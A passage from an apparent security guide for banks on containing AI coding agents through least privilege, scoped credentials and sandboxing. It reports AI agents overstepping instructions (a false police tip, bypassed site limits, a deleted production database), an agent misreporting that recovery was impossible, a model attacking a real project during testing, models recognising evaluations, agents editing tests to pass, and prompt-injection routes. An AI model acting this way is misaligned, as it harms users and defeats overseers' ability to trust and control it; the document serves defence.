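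This 96 per cent is not directly comparable with the benchmark's 0.1 per cent. The exercise repeated one prompt that a skilled researcher had written and that had already worked, so it does not measure how often phishing succeeds in general. Greater capability may still not prevent this kind of attack, because users want an agent that reliably carries out their instructions, and in this exercise those instructions were malicious.

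The payments developer could easily end up in the employee's position by pasting into the agent a bug report that contains a stranger's steps for reproducing a fault.

### Five questions for a proposed control

A reviewer can assess any proposed control by asking what harm it prevents, who can test it, whether it still holds after an update, whether it is independent of what it controls, and what happens when it fails. The merge rule, which requires a second developer's approval, does well on all five. It prevents one specific harm, and anyone with a test account can try to break it. It stays the same when the model is updated, and the agent does not run it. If an administrator switches it off, a nightly script can list the merges that went through without a second approval.

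The first question is hard to answer for a capable model, because its good judgement is supposed to prevent every kind of harm rather than a specific one. The bank could write the harms into the agent's instructions, but a list of forbidden actions always has gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, although the impact was minimal.

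Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police department's online form. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Haiku 4.5 was not one of Anthropic's strongest models, so the case is weak evidence about the best ones. It is better evidence about lists of forbidden actions, because the people who wrote this one knew the model well and still left out form submissions.

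*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company did not rely on a longer list of instructions or wait for a better model.

A bank can test a hosted model, but one clean run proves little because the model may respond differently to the same request next time. If an agent resists an attack in all of n independent runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Thirty clean runs therefore show only that the rate is probably below 10 per cent, and the bank would need about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. Those runs would cover only the attack that the testers tried. The merge rule needs far fewer test runs because it produces the same result each time for the same kind of request.

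Updating the model then weakens the evidence from all of those runs. Newer models are usually better overall, but a supplier cannot promise that they will be better at everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on the company's standard safety tests compared with the previous model, Mythos 5. Those tests cover subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, so they do not show that the new model was a worse coding agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

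APRA also found that the firms it examined relied on checks of samples or at a single point in time. Such checks suit a stable system but not a model whose behaviour can change, and few of the firms monitored their models continuously for such changes.

The model fails the fourth question completely if it is the only safeguard, because the bank would be relying on the agent to control itself. A planted instruction that misleads the agent affects both the action the agent proposes and its judgement of whether that action is safe. Banks already avoid this problem among staff through separation of duties, which stops one person from both making and approving a sensitive change. A separate reviewing model is better, though one from the same supplier may miss some of the same problems.

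When the model's judgement fails and nothing else limits the agent, the command runs with the developer's rights, and both the laptop and the cloud provider treat it as legitimate. Anthropic warns that after a successful prompt injection, the log may contain only an authorised request that worked. If a credential was stolen, the bank might not find out until someone uses it weeks later.

### What a test shows when the model suspects one

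Security reviewers have to assume that a product behaves in use as it does in tests. This is reasonable for a door lock or a firewall, which cannot recognise a test, but less reasonable for current AI models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. In December 2026 it warned in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. In 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI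 had expected.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but the possibility that it does reduces what a reviewer can learn from a pass. If a safe model would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time and an unsafe one only 20 per cent, a pass is about five times as likely from the safe model, which makes it useful evidence. But if the unsafe model recognises the test in 96 per cent of runs and behaves exactly like the safe one in those runs, it would pass about 96 per cent of the time, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a pass.

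That is the worst case, and researchers do not yet know how close real models come to it. In its own behaviour audits, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

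Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to formally assess a model because its frequent remarks about tests made the results unreliable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes what appears to be the same case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

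A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated versions of the evaluation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

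A coding agent at a bank could make the same mistake. If the payments team's test database holds invented customers, the agent might wrongly conclude that the live system next to it is also a test system.

Reviewers can make their tests more realistic and check whether the model seems to notice that it is being tested. The developers of the Beam model compare how often it mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during normal use. If the rates are similar, the tests probably do not stand out to the model. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

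A bank learns more from a bad test result than from a good one. If the agent sends out a fake credential from a test laptop, the security staff have found a real problem. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the agent leaves the credential alone, it may do the same in normal use, or it may have detected that the laptop looked artificial. A test of the merge rule does not have this weakness, because the code-hosting service blocks an unapproved merge whether or not the model detects the test.

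### Staff and fraud filters also fail

The payments team could object that this standard is unfair. Bank staff make mistakes, fall for phishing emails and occasionally steal, and nobody can test a new employee 3,000 times. People also behave better when they know an auditor is watching. If the bank lets fallible people work on payments software, it seems inconsistent to refuse a model that may be less fallible.

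Banks also accept software that works by probability. A fraud filter estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent and holds the suspicious ones. It misses some frauds and delays some honest customers, but banks still use it.

Both objections are right that a control does not have to be perfect. If it did, the bank would have to reject its own staff, its fraud filter and most of its other safeguards. But staff and filters operate within limits, shown in the table, that neither objection accounts for.

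| Who or what acts | How it can fail | Fixed limits on the damage | How the bank finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments clerk | Tiredness, error or fraud | A maximum payment and a second approver for large amounts | Daily reconciliation of accounts, complaints and audits |
| Fraud filter | Misses a fraud or holds a genuine payment | It can only score or hold payments, and transaction limits apply whatever the score | Customers report frauds, so the bank can count many of the misses |
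| Coding agent on the payments laptop, as requested | Mistake, overreach or prompt injection | Only the limits on the developer's own account, which can reach the deployment key | Perhaps only when someone uses a stolen credential |

Years of good work are evidence of a clerk's ability, so a bank may sensibly raise the clerk's payment limit. The bank still keeps a limit and does not let the clerk approve their own large payments. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to let it do more as it builds up a good record, without giving it access to the deployment key.

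A bank has reasons to give an agent less access than the developer using it, even though the developer already has the deployment key. The agent is more likely to act on instructions hidden in a software package's documentation. It also works much faster, so it could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, and the bank cannot discipline it afterwards. But if one tired developer could release faulty payment code alone, the bank should fix that problem even if it never approves an agent.

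The fraud filter also has the advantage of regular feedback. The bank processes many payments, and customers usually complain when money disappears, so its analysts can estimate how many frauds the filter misses and adjust it. Serious failures by a coding agent should be much rarer and may not lead to a complaint. The bank could run an agent for a year without an incident and still not know whether the agent was safe or nobody had attacked it.

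The automatic reviewer in Claude Code resembles a fraud filter more closely than the agent does. Its only job is to check actions that another model proposes, and its miss rate has been measured. A bank could reasonably accept it as one layer, preferably after measuring the miss rate on its own developers' work. The fixed limits would still have to contain the actions that the reviewer missed.

Fixed limits also fail. Sandboxes have flaws and administrators make mistakes when they set permissions, which is a good reason to use several limits and test each of them. But when an engineer finds a hole in a sandbox, other people can usually reproduce it, fix it and check that the fix works, whereas a supplier that trains a model to resist one malicious prompt can't be sure that it will resist a reworded version.

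### APRA's finding on preventive controls

Banks do not always apply this reasoning to their own AI tools. In its 2025 review, APRA was also concerned about staff using AI tools outside the approved controls. The firms often lacked preventive controls and relied mainly on written policy or on measures that detect problems afterwards. APRA would have preferred enforceable technical restrictions.

APRA was describing rules for people, but a bank that trusts a capable model to restrain itself has much the same weakness. Instructing an agent never to touch production is like giving an employee a written policy. The model may follow the instruction more reliably than most employees would, but nothing stops the action when it doesn't. Logging the action helps the investigation but cannot recover a credential that has already left the bank.

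AISI drew a similar conclusion from its own incident in July. It improved its sandboxing and monitoring on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A bank can apply the same principle to a developer's laptop, though there customers' money is at stake.

Once such limits are in place, a better model lowers the residual risk, and the bank can reasonably give it more freedom within them. Anthropic takes this approach with Claude Code, offering a ready-made isolated environment where it can run without asking for approval at every step. The head of payments could let a well-tested model edit a separate branch and run tests on invented data without asking, but require a weaker model to ask first. The deployment key would stay off the machine in both cases.

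## Least privilege for agents

Keeping the deployment key away from the payments team's agent applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its current task needs. The idea is decades old, but organisations rarely achieve it even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, had more access than they needed. It also cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. People seldom remove spare access because it causes no trouble while nobody uses it.

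Coding agents are more likely to use privileges they don't need. In tests across 544 scenarios, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than the job required in over 30 per cent of cases.

### How an agent inherits its user's access

When the payments developer starts a terminal agent, the laptop's operating system treats the agent as the developer. It checks which account a program runs under and cannot distinguish a person's commands from a model's. If the developer signed in to the bank's cloud provider that morning, the agent can use that login too.

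Environment variables are a common source of this ambient authority, the access an agent has without requesting it. They are named values, often including passwords, that the system passes to every program started from the same session. The test suite and the installation script of any package the agent downloads therefore receive them too. In Goel's experiment, described earlier, an undefended agent accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs.

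An agent can also gain access through another system. Suppose the payments agent's only credential lets it save changes to a separate branch. The bank's build service might test that branch automatically, using powerful credentials of its own. Because the agent can edit the tests, it can influence what the build service runs. Goel calls this privilege amplification, and a build script sent out secrets in all ten undefended runs of such a scenario. The security staff should therefore ask what the agent can make other systems do, and run its branches in a build job without production credentials.

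### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its access on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

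Agents are easier to confuse than compilers because they accept requests in ordinary language. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to files across a company's devices. An insider who isn't on the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider's don't.

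A stranger can also benefit from an agent's access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led a user's agent to read the user's private repositories and publish them. GitHub allowed the requests because the agent presented a valid credential. At the bank, an instruction in a customer's email could have the same effect if the text were copied into a ticket.

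### A separate identity and a grant for each task

The bank can replace inherited access with access that somebody has to grant, starting by giving the agent its own identity and keys. The bank could then suspend a misbehaving agent without locking out the developer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents running, and denying access to any agent or key that is not on the register.

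Giving an agent a separate identity can weaken security if its account has too many permissions. Goel describes a company-wide agent that let staff obtain source code they had no permission to open. One remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, a credential that lets the agent act for a particular user without exceeding that user's rights. The organisation has to issue and manage these tokens, and tokens with narrow permissions can hinder work.

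The developer next gives the agent a grant that names the operations it may perform for the task and the resources it may use, such as "read this repository and edit this branch". A grant of "developer access" is too broad because it covers everything on the laptop.

The agent receives a short-lived credential that permits only the access it has been granted. GitHub can already issue an app a token that lasts one hour and works only for named repositories and permissions. A stolen token would be useless weeks later, but an attacker who used it within minutes would usually have time to copy a repository.

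Each service should check the agent's rights at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps using it without further checks. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and uses the old permission to reach customers' accounts. The agencies want a central system to verify identity and permission for each request, and agents to prove their identity again before every privileged call.

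The agent's access should end when the task does, and the bank should be able to revoke it sooner. Revocation takes time, because some services cache tokens and requests already under way may finish. The security staff can measure the delay by revoking a token during a trial run and timing how long it takes for a request to be refused. They should also make sure the agent cannot renew or widen its own access.

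### The payments agent's effective access

The agent's effective access is what remains after all three sets of limits apply:

effective access = user's rights ∩ agent's policy ∩ task's grant

The symbol ∩ means "intersection", so an action must be in all three sets to go ahead. Each set contains pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "read" and "the payments repository". The user's rights come from the bank's existing access system. The security staff write the agent's policy, which applies to every task, and the developer chooses the grant when starting each task.

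The table shows how this applies to the failing test. The policy here is slightly broader than the one-page version the bank might show an examiner, because it also lets the developer add tickets and package downloads to a grant.

| Action | Developer's rights | Agent's policy | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payments repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Edit a separate branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted |
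| Run tests against the test database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Read the ticket about this failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Read other tickets | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Download a new version of a package | Yes | Yes | No | Refused unless the developer adds it |
| Change the fraud-scoring model | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Use the developer's cloud credentials | Yes | No | No | Refused |
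| Use the production deployment key | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The team's original request would give the agent everything marked "Yes" in the developer's rights column. Checking those rights blocks nothing in this example, but it matters when people's jobs change. If the developer moved to another team, the agent would lose access to the payments repository at the next check. A new colleague with read-only access could not use the agent to edit the code.

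Least privilege is usually applied to each permission separately, but some harm comes from combining permissions. Reading a ticket, reading private code and contacting an outside website are all ordinary actions, but an agent that can do all three could follow instructions in a ticket and send the code to an outside website. The organisation therefore has to restrict the agent's network traffic as well.

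The rule also works only if every route passes through the checks. Limiting a GitHub token does not protect a deployment key in a readable file on the same laptop. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding assumption in their proposal, since tools often hold credentials that nobody has accounted for. The payments agent would have to run under another account or in a container, without access to the developer's files.

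### Four ways to enforce the limits

The table compares four common mechanisms. Most organisations will need more than one, because each covers only part of the agent's access.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Can the developer override it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository-scoped token | What the code-hosting service lets the agent do | Yes, by supplying a broader token, unless the organisation blocks those | Does not cover other systems |
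| Credential broker | Whether the agent can see a secret | No, if someone else runs the broker and the developer has no copy of the secret | The agent can still misuse the connection |
| Command allow and deny rules | Which commands the harness runs without asking, or at all | Often, when the rules are in the developer's own settings | A command's name may not show what it will do |
| Centrally managed settings | The tool's permissions on every managed machine | Not through ordinary settings | Does not cover other tools |

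Parkinson and colleagues show how much access a repository-scoped token can remove. An older type of GitHub token with the broad "repo" permission gives a connected agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. The token that AWS exposed in the Amazon Q incident was also too broad, and a narrower one might have kept the attacker's code out of the release.

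The code-hosting service enforces the token's limits, so nothing the agent does on the laptop can widen them. But these tokens generally apply to whole repositories. To protect the fraud-scoring model, the bank would have to move it to another repository or make the service reject the agent's changes to the model's files.

A credential broker is a program that keeps a secret outside the agent's environment and adds it to approved requests. With a broker, the payments agent could query the test database without having the password, so an attacker couldn't steal the password through the agent. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar feature for hosted sessions of Claude Code, which can use stored "network secrets" without having access to their values. If the database account can delete tables, the payments agent can still delete them through the broker, so the account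 needs narrow rights too.

Command rules are part of the harness. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that in manual mode Claude Code reads files in its working directory without asking, but asks before it edits most files or runs most commands. If the user chooses not to be asked again, approval for file edits lasts until the session ends, but approval for a command is permanent in that repository. If a developer chooses this option for a command during one repair in March, the command could still be approved in December, whereas under least privilege the approval would end with the repair.

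Claude Code lets each developer customise their own settings, so the settings a team shares through its repository are only a starting point. Settings an administrator manages centrally override the developer's. But if the central policy only lists forbidden actions, the developer can still approve everything else, so the bank should check whether it can make the tool ignore personal rules. It should also check who has administrator rights on the laptops, since those people may be able to change the central settings.

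Suppliers are extending central control beyond commands. *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GitHub began to let administrators decide which files, network addresses and stored passwords Copilot can reach inside JetBrains code editors. Administrators can also verify that the limits are in force, which provides useful evidence of operating effectiveness that a written policy cannot. The limits would not cover a developer who switched to another agent.

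### Where matching commands by name falls short

A command rule compares text, but the same program can have very different effects depending on its arguments. `find` searches for files, but one of its options deletes whatever it finds. `watch` runs other commands repeatedly. Anthropic gives separate instructions for approving these two cases. It also offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show the user everything the choice would allow.

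Allow rules are safer than deny rules. Many programs can read a file or send data, so a deny rule that blocks one leaves the others available, whereas anything not on an allow list needs approval. But even a short allow list can permit far more than it seems to. Anthropic's example of a saved approval covers a project's test command, which runs whatever code the tests contain. The payments agent edits and runs tests, so permission to run them is in effect permission to run any program the agent can write.

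The bank can't remove the test command without making the agent useless, so it has to limit what the tests can reach by restricting the account's permissions and the environment they run in. Command rules are still worth having because they prevent accidents and spare the developer some approval prompts.

### JPMorgan's Devspace

JPMorgan Chase appears to have moved its agents off employees' desktops for similar reasons. Developers in the bank's early pilots ran Claude directly on their desktops, which gave it broad access, according to *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan* (Blake, 2026). A system called Devspace now runs Claude in containers on Amazon's cloud, grants permissions for each task, and gives Claude no standing access to employees' credentials or internal systems.

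This is close to what the payments team needs, but the evidence is weak. Blake writes for a small news site and names no source for the description of Devspace. Blake attributes the spending cap in the headline to internal messages reported in September 2026, but doesn't make clear whether the same messages described Devspace. The article also omits who approves a grant, how long one lasts and how often Devspace refuses a request.

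JPMorgan Chase's public position is at least consistent with the account. *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans* (Holland, 2026) quotes the bank's chief information officer, Lori Beer, as saying that security has to be "front and center of everything we do". It also mentions the bank's decision to prohibit outside agents from operating in its environment. Neither confirms how Devspace works, so another bank could borrow the design but should not cite the account as proof that the design is effective.

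Blake adds that JPMorgan plans to deploy agents that run for hours, then days, then weeks. Short-lived credentials become harder to manage over such periods, because a one-hour token would need 167 renewals in a week and nobody would want to approve each one. If the system renewed tokens automatically, a stolen token would still expire quickly, but an agent that had gone wrong could keep working. Before each renewal, the system would need to check that the task was still open and that the agent still needed the access.

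### The Replit database deletion

An agent with write access to a live database can delete data even when told not to make changes without permission. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, although he had told it not to make any more changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

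Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version, although the agent had wrongly reported that this would not work. Both accounts are first-hand, but neither is an independent investigation. They agree that an agent doing development work could write to the live database, which is what matters most for a security review.

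The deletion involved no attacker, and the agent had a clear instruction to stop. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Separating the databases would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had misread every instruction. In the payments team's table, the grant covers only the test database, so the same mistake would delete only fictitious customer records.

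A bank might not recover so easily. Restoring yesterday's copy of a payments database would erase the record of today's payments, some of which would already have reached other banks. Backups also don't help when an agent discloses data instead of deleting it.

### When nobody knows what the task will need

In practice, the payments developer may not know what access to grant the agent. The test might be failing because of a bug in the code, a new version of a package, a changed table in the test database or a fault in another team's service. Each cause needs different access, and the developer is asking for the agent's help because the cause is unknown. A grant that covers every possibility would give the agent close to the same access as the developer's own account.

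Permissions that are too narrow can delay an agent's work and can also lead it to mask a fault instead of fixing it. Suppose a test fails because of a fault in a package that the agent is not allowed to download. The agent might correctly report that it is stuck, or it might change the test until it passes, because the test is one of the few things it can edit.

The agent can ask for more access each time it needs some, but developers grow tired and less attentive as the requests mount up, and may eventually grant broad access just to finish the job. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

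Dividing the task helps limit the agent's permissions. The developer first allows the agent to read the code, run the test and explain the failure. The developer then grants the further permissions that the explanation supports, such as editing two files or downloading one package. This usually takes one extra decision, which the developer makes knowing more about the fault.

### Permissions with a price

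Parkinson and colleagues propose a more automatic method called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more, up to an outer limit that its owner sets. The extra access expires automatically and uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each choice would use. A separate ceiling lists actions and combinations of actions that the agent may not take, however much budget it has.

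Earlier research looked at pricing access for people. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community suggested paying for access with risk tokens, and later systems gave employees periodic budgets. Researchers worried that constant decisions about prices would burden staff, and that people might spend whatever was left before a period ended. An agent can compare prices at every step without tiring, but the prospect of an audit doesn't deter it, so a separate system has to enforce its budget.

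In the proposal, the cost per minute is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main one consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If one of the three is present, s is 1.5, and if two are present, it is 3. The system always refuses the third.

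Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent repairing a failed build in a public repository. The agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so borrowing read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a way to send data out, so both permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 after the increase for a repeated request. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for another six uses 93 units, while borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

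In a second example, a planted instruction leads the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the ninth becomes too expensive. The owner then sees a single request covering 22 repositories, which looks odd for an agent that is supposed to summarise comments. The system twice blocks the agent from publishing anything. The second time, the agent's access to the private code has already ended, but the code may still be in its context.

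These results come from a short simulation, which Parkinson and colleagues say is not an empirical result. They chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible. They have not yet tested whether real agents would choose cheaper permissions when shown the prices. Agents might ignore the prices, or save so much of the budget that they fail the task. The proposed experiment would compare agents given no signal, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible prices alone, or visible prices with an enforced budget.

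The ceiling and the budget work without the agent's cooperation, provided every route to a resource goes through the system. The ceiling mattered more in the simulation. The agent had access to each private repository for 11 to 18 minutes, and an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise organisations to use the ceiling to control access whose misuse cannot be undone, or to require approval for each use.

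The ceiling could also block the payments team's legitimate work. A ticket with a customer's text is untrusted input, and the bank's private code is sensitive data, so the agent has two of the three properties as soon as it starts. It can then save its repair to a private branch only if the bank limits its definition of a forbidden change to public or outside destinations. The developer could also summarise the ticket so that the agent doesn't read the customer's text, although untrusted text might still arrive in a package's documentation.

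### How narrow to make the grant

The payments team can measure how often a narrow grant would fail without waiting for this research. It could take 20 recent test repairs and list the access each one needed. If 17 needed only the repository and the test database, a standard grant for those two would leave the developer with three requests to consider. If instead 12 of the 20 also needed a new package, that grant would be too narrow, and the bank might let the agent download packages from an approved list.

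How broad an agent's permissions should be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Read access to one more internal test log does little harm, so the developer could add it with a single click. Access to another team's private code should require a deliberate decision, and whoever makes it should see the task and the exact permissions requested. Parkinson and colleagues want that information to come from the system that issues the credentials, because a planted instruction could influence the agent's own explanation.

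Even many failed repairs would not justify giving the agent the deployment key, because fixing a test does not require releasing code. If a repair cannot proceed without production access, the developer can take over.

The standard grant will need revising as the work changes. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the system should propose adding permissions that agents keep borrowing and removing those they never use, and that the owner should decide. Frequent use doesn't show that an agent can safely hold a permission all the time. A series of reasonable additions could also give the agent nearly as much access as the developer, so the owner should review the whole grant each time, not just the latest addition.

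## Isolation of the agent from machines and networks

Narrow permissions protect the bank only if the payments agent cannot bypass them, for example by reading a cloud credential from the developer's disk. Isolation means running the agent's commands in an environment that lacks such files and allows only approved network connections. It also limits programs whose behaviour nobody can predict from their names, such as a test suite the agent has just edited.

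### What each boundary separates

Every program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The main types of isolation differ in how much of the kernel and the machine the agent's commands share with other software.

An operating-system sandbox runs a command directly on the host machine under extra kernel rules. The command shares the host's kernel and usually its disk, but the kernel blocks any file access or network connection that the rules don't allow. macOS includes a sandboxing framework called Seatbelt, and coding agents on Linux often use a small program called bubblewrap.

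A container has its own files, list of running programs and network settings, but it shares the host's kernel. Code inside it could escape through a kernel flaw or, more simply, through a configuration mistake. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to manage containers, effectively gives access to the whole host.

gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It sits between a container and the host's kernel and handles most of the container's requests itself, so the code inside can exploit fewer flaws in the host's kernel. It slows some build tools down and is not compatible with all of them.

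A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker would usually have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts faster. A hosted workspace is a container or VM on another computer, so even a complete escape from it would not reach the developer's laptop.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give the approximate startup times shown in the table.

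| Boundary | Shared with the host | Cost | Failure that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel and usually the disk | 6 to 30 milliseconds to start | A loose file rule or a kernel flaw exposes the laptop |
| Container | The kernel | About 300 milliseconds to start, plus the upkeep of container images | A kernel flaw, or a setting that exposes the host |
| Container with gVisor | The hardware and a small part of the kernel | About 200 milliseconds to start; slower build tools | A flaw in gVisor, or a folder shared by mistake |
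| MicroVM or full VM | The hardware | About 100 milliseconds to start a microVM; more time and memory for a full VM | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a folder shared by mistake |
| Hosted workspace | Nothing on the laptop | The provider's fee and a network connection | Misuse of the code and credentials copied there |

Even a strong boundary does not protect the files and credentials a bank places inside it. Anthropic points out that an agent can still alter any project folder it can write to and, if it has a network connection, leak anything it can read. A VM with open internet access that holds the payments repository and the deployment key would be less safe than a well-configured sandbox without the key.

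The right boundary also depends on who uses the agent. Anthropic runs code from its chat product in gVisor containers on its own servers. It gave Claude Code an operating-system sandbox because developers can usually judge an unusual command when the agent asks to run one. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a full VM because most of its users can't judge such commands. By that reasoning, a bank would need a stronger boundary for coding agents used by its traders than for those used by its engineers.

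### One test command in Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose the payments agent is Claude Code running on a Linux laptop with the built-in sandbox switched on, and it proposes to run the failing test. After the harness approves the command, the sandbox limits which files the command can use and which hosts it can reach.

According to Anthropic, the command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. Even there, the kernel blocks changes to certain files, such as Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that git runs automatically, because a changed file could later run outside the sandbox. But by default the command can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. There is no built-in list of secrets to block, so the bank would have to add the cloud credentials and the deployment key to the rules itself.

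The test command then starts other programs, perhaps a compiler and a test runner, which all inherit the sandbox's limits. Command rules cannot limit these programs. However, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead, and connectors on the laptop run with the developer's full access. A sandbox rule that hides the deployment key from the test command therefore does not hide it from the agent's file-reading tool.

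The command also has no direct network access. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections to approved hosts. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so the payments team's test could not connect to the test database even if the bank approved the address.

The developer could exclude the test command from the sandbox, but it would then run with the developer's full access, and the agent could edit the tests to run its own code with that access. A safer test command would start its own temporary database inside the sandbox and fill it with invented customers. The bank could also put the whole agent and the database in one container or VM, which would bring the file tools and connectors inside the boundary too.

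Running the whole agent in a sandbox also helps contain code that runs before the agent's first command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a malicious project run code as soon as a developer opened it in Claude Code, before Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder. A sandbox around shell commands alone would have started too late to contain that code. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before processing the project's settings.

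### Files, packages and secrets

An administrator can make a host folder visible inside a container or VM by mounting it. The payments team could mount a fresh copy of the repository as writable and the fraud-scoring model as read-only, and leave out the developer's home folder. Anthropic also offers a mode in Cowork that lets the agent change files but not delete them. A link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must work out where the link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

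The agent may need to download software packages, and many packages run a script during installation. A package mirror is an internal copy of a public registry, and the bank can limit it to packages it has checked. If the agent's environment can reach the mirror but not the public registry, a new malicious package cannot get in until somebody adds it to the mirror. The agent also cannot publish the bank's code as a package if the mirror accepts no uploads from it.

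OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that hosted Codex sessions begin with a setup phase, which installs the project's packages with network access and any secrets it needs. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline by default. The payments team could do the same with its own container. If the repair needed another package, the developer would add it and rerun the setup.

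Egress controls, which restrict outgoing traffic, work only when combined with limits on file access. If outgoing traffic is unrestricted, an agent that obeys a planted instruction can send out any file it can read. Anthropic warns that an agent without file limits could change system files to regain network access.

Secrets are safest outside the boundary, where a credential broker can add them to approved requests. Claude Code's sandbox has a version of this called masking. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real password in requests to hosts that the administrator has named. That setting is worth filling in, because if the administrator names no hosts, the proxy sends the real password to any approved host to which the command sends the placeholder. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental.

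### Which coding agents include a sandbox

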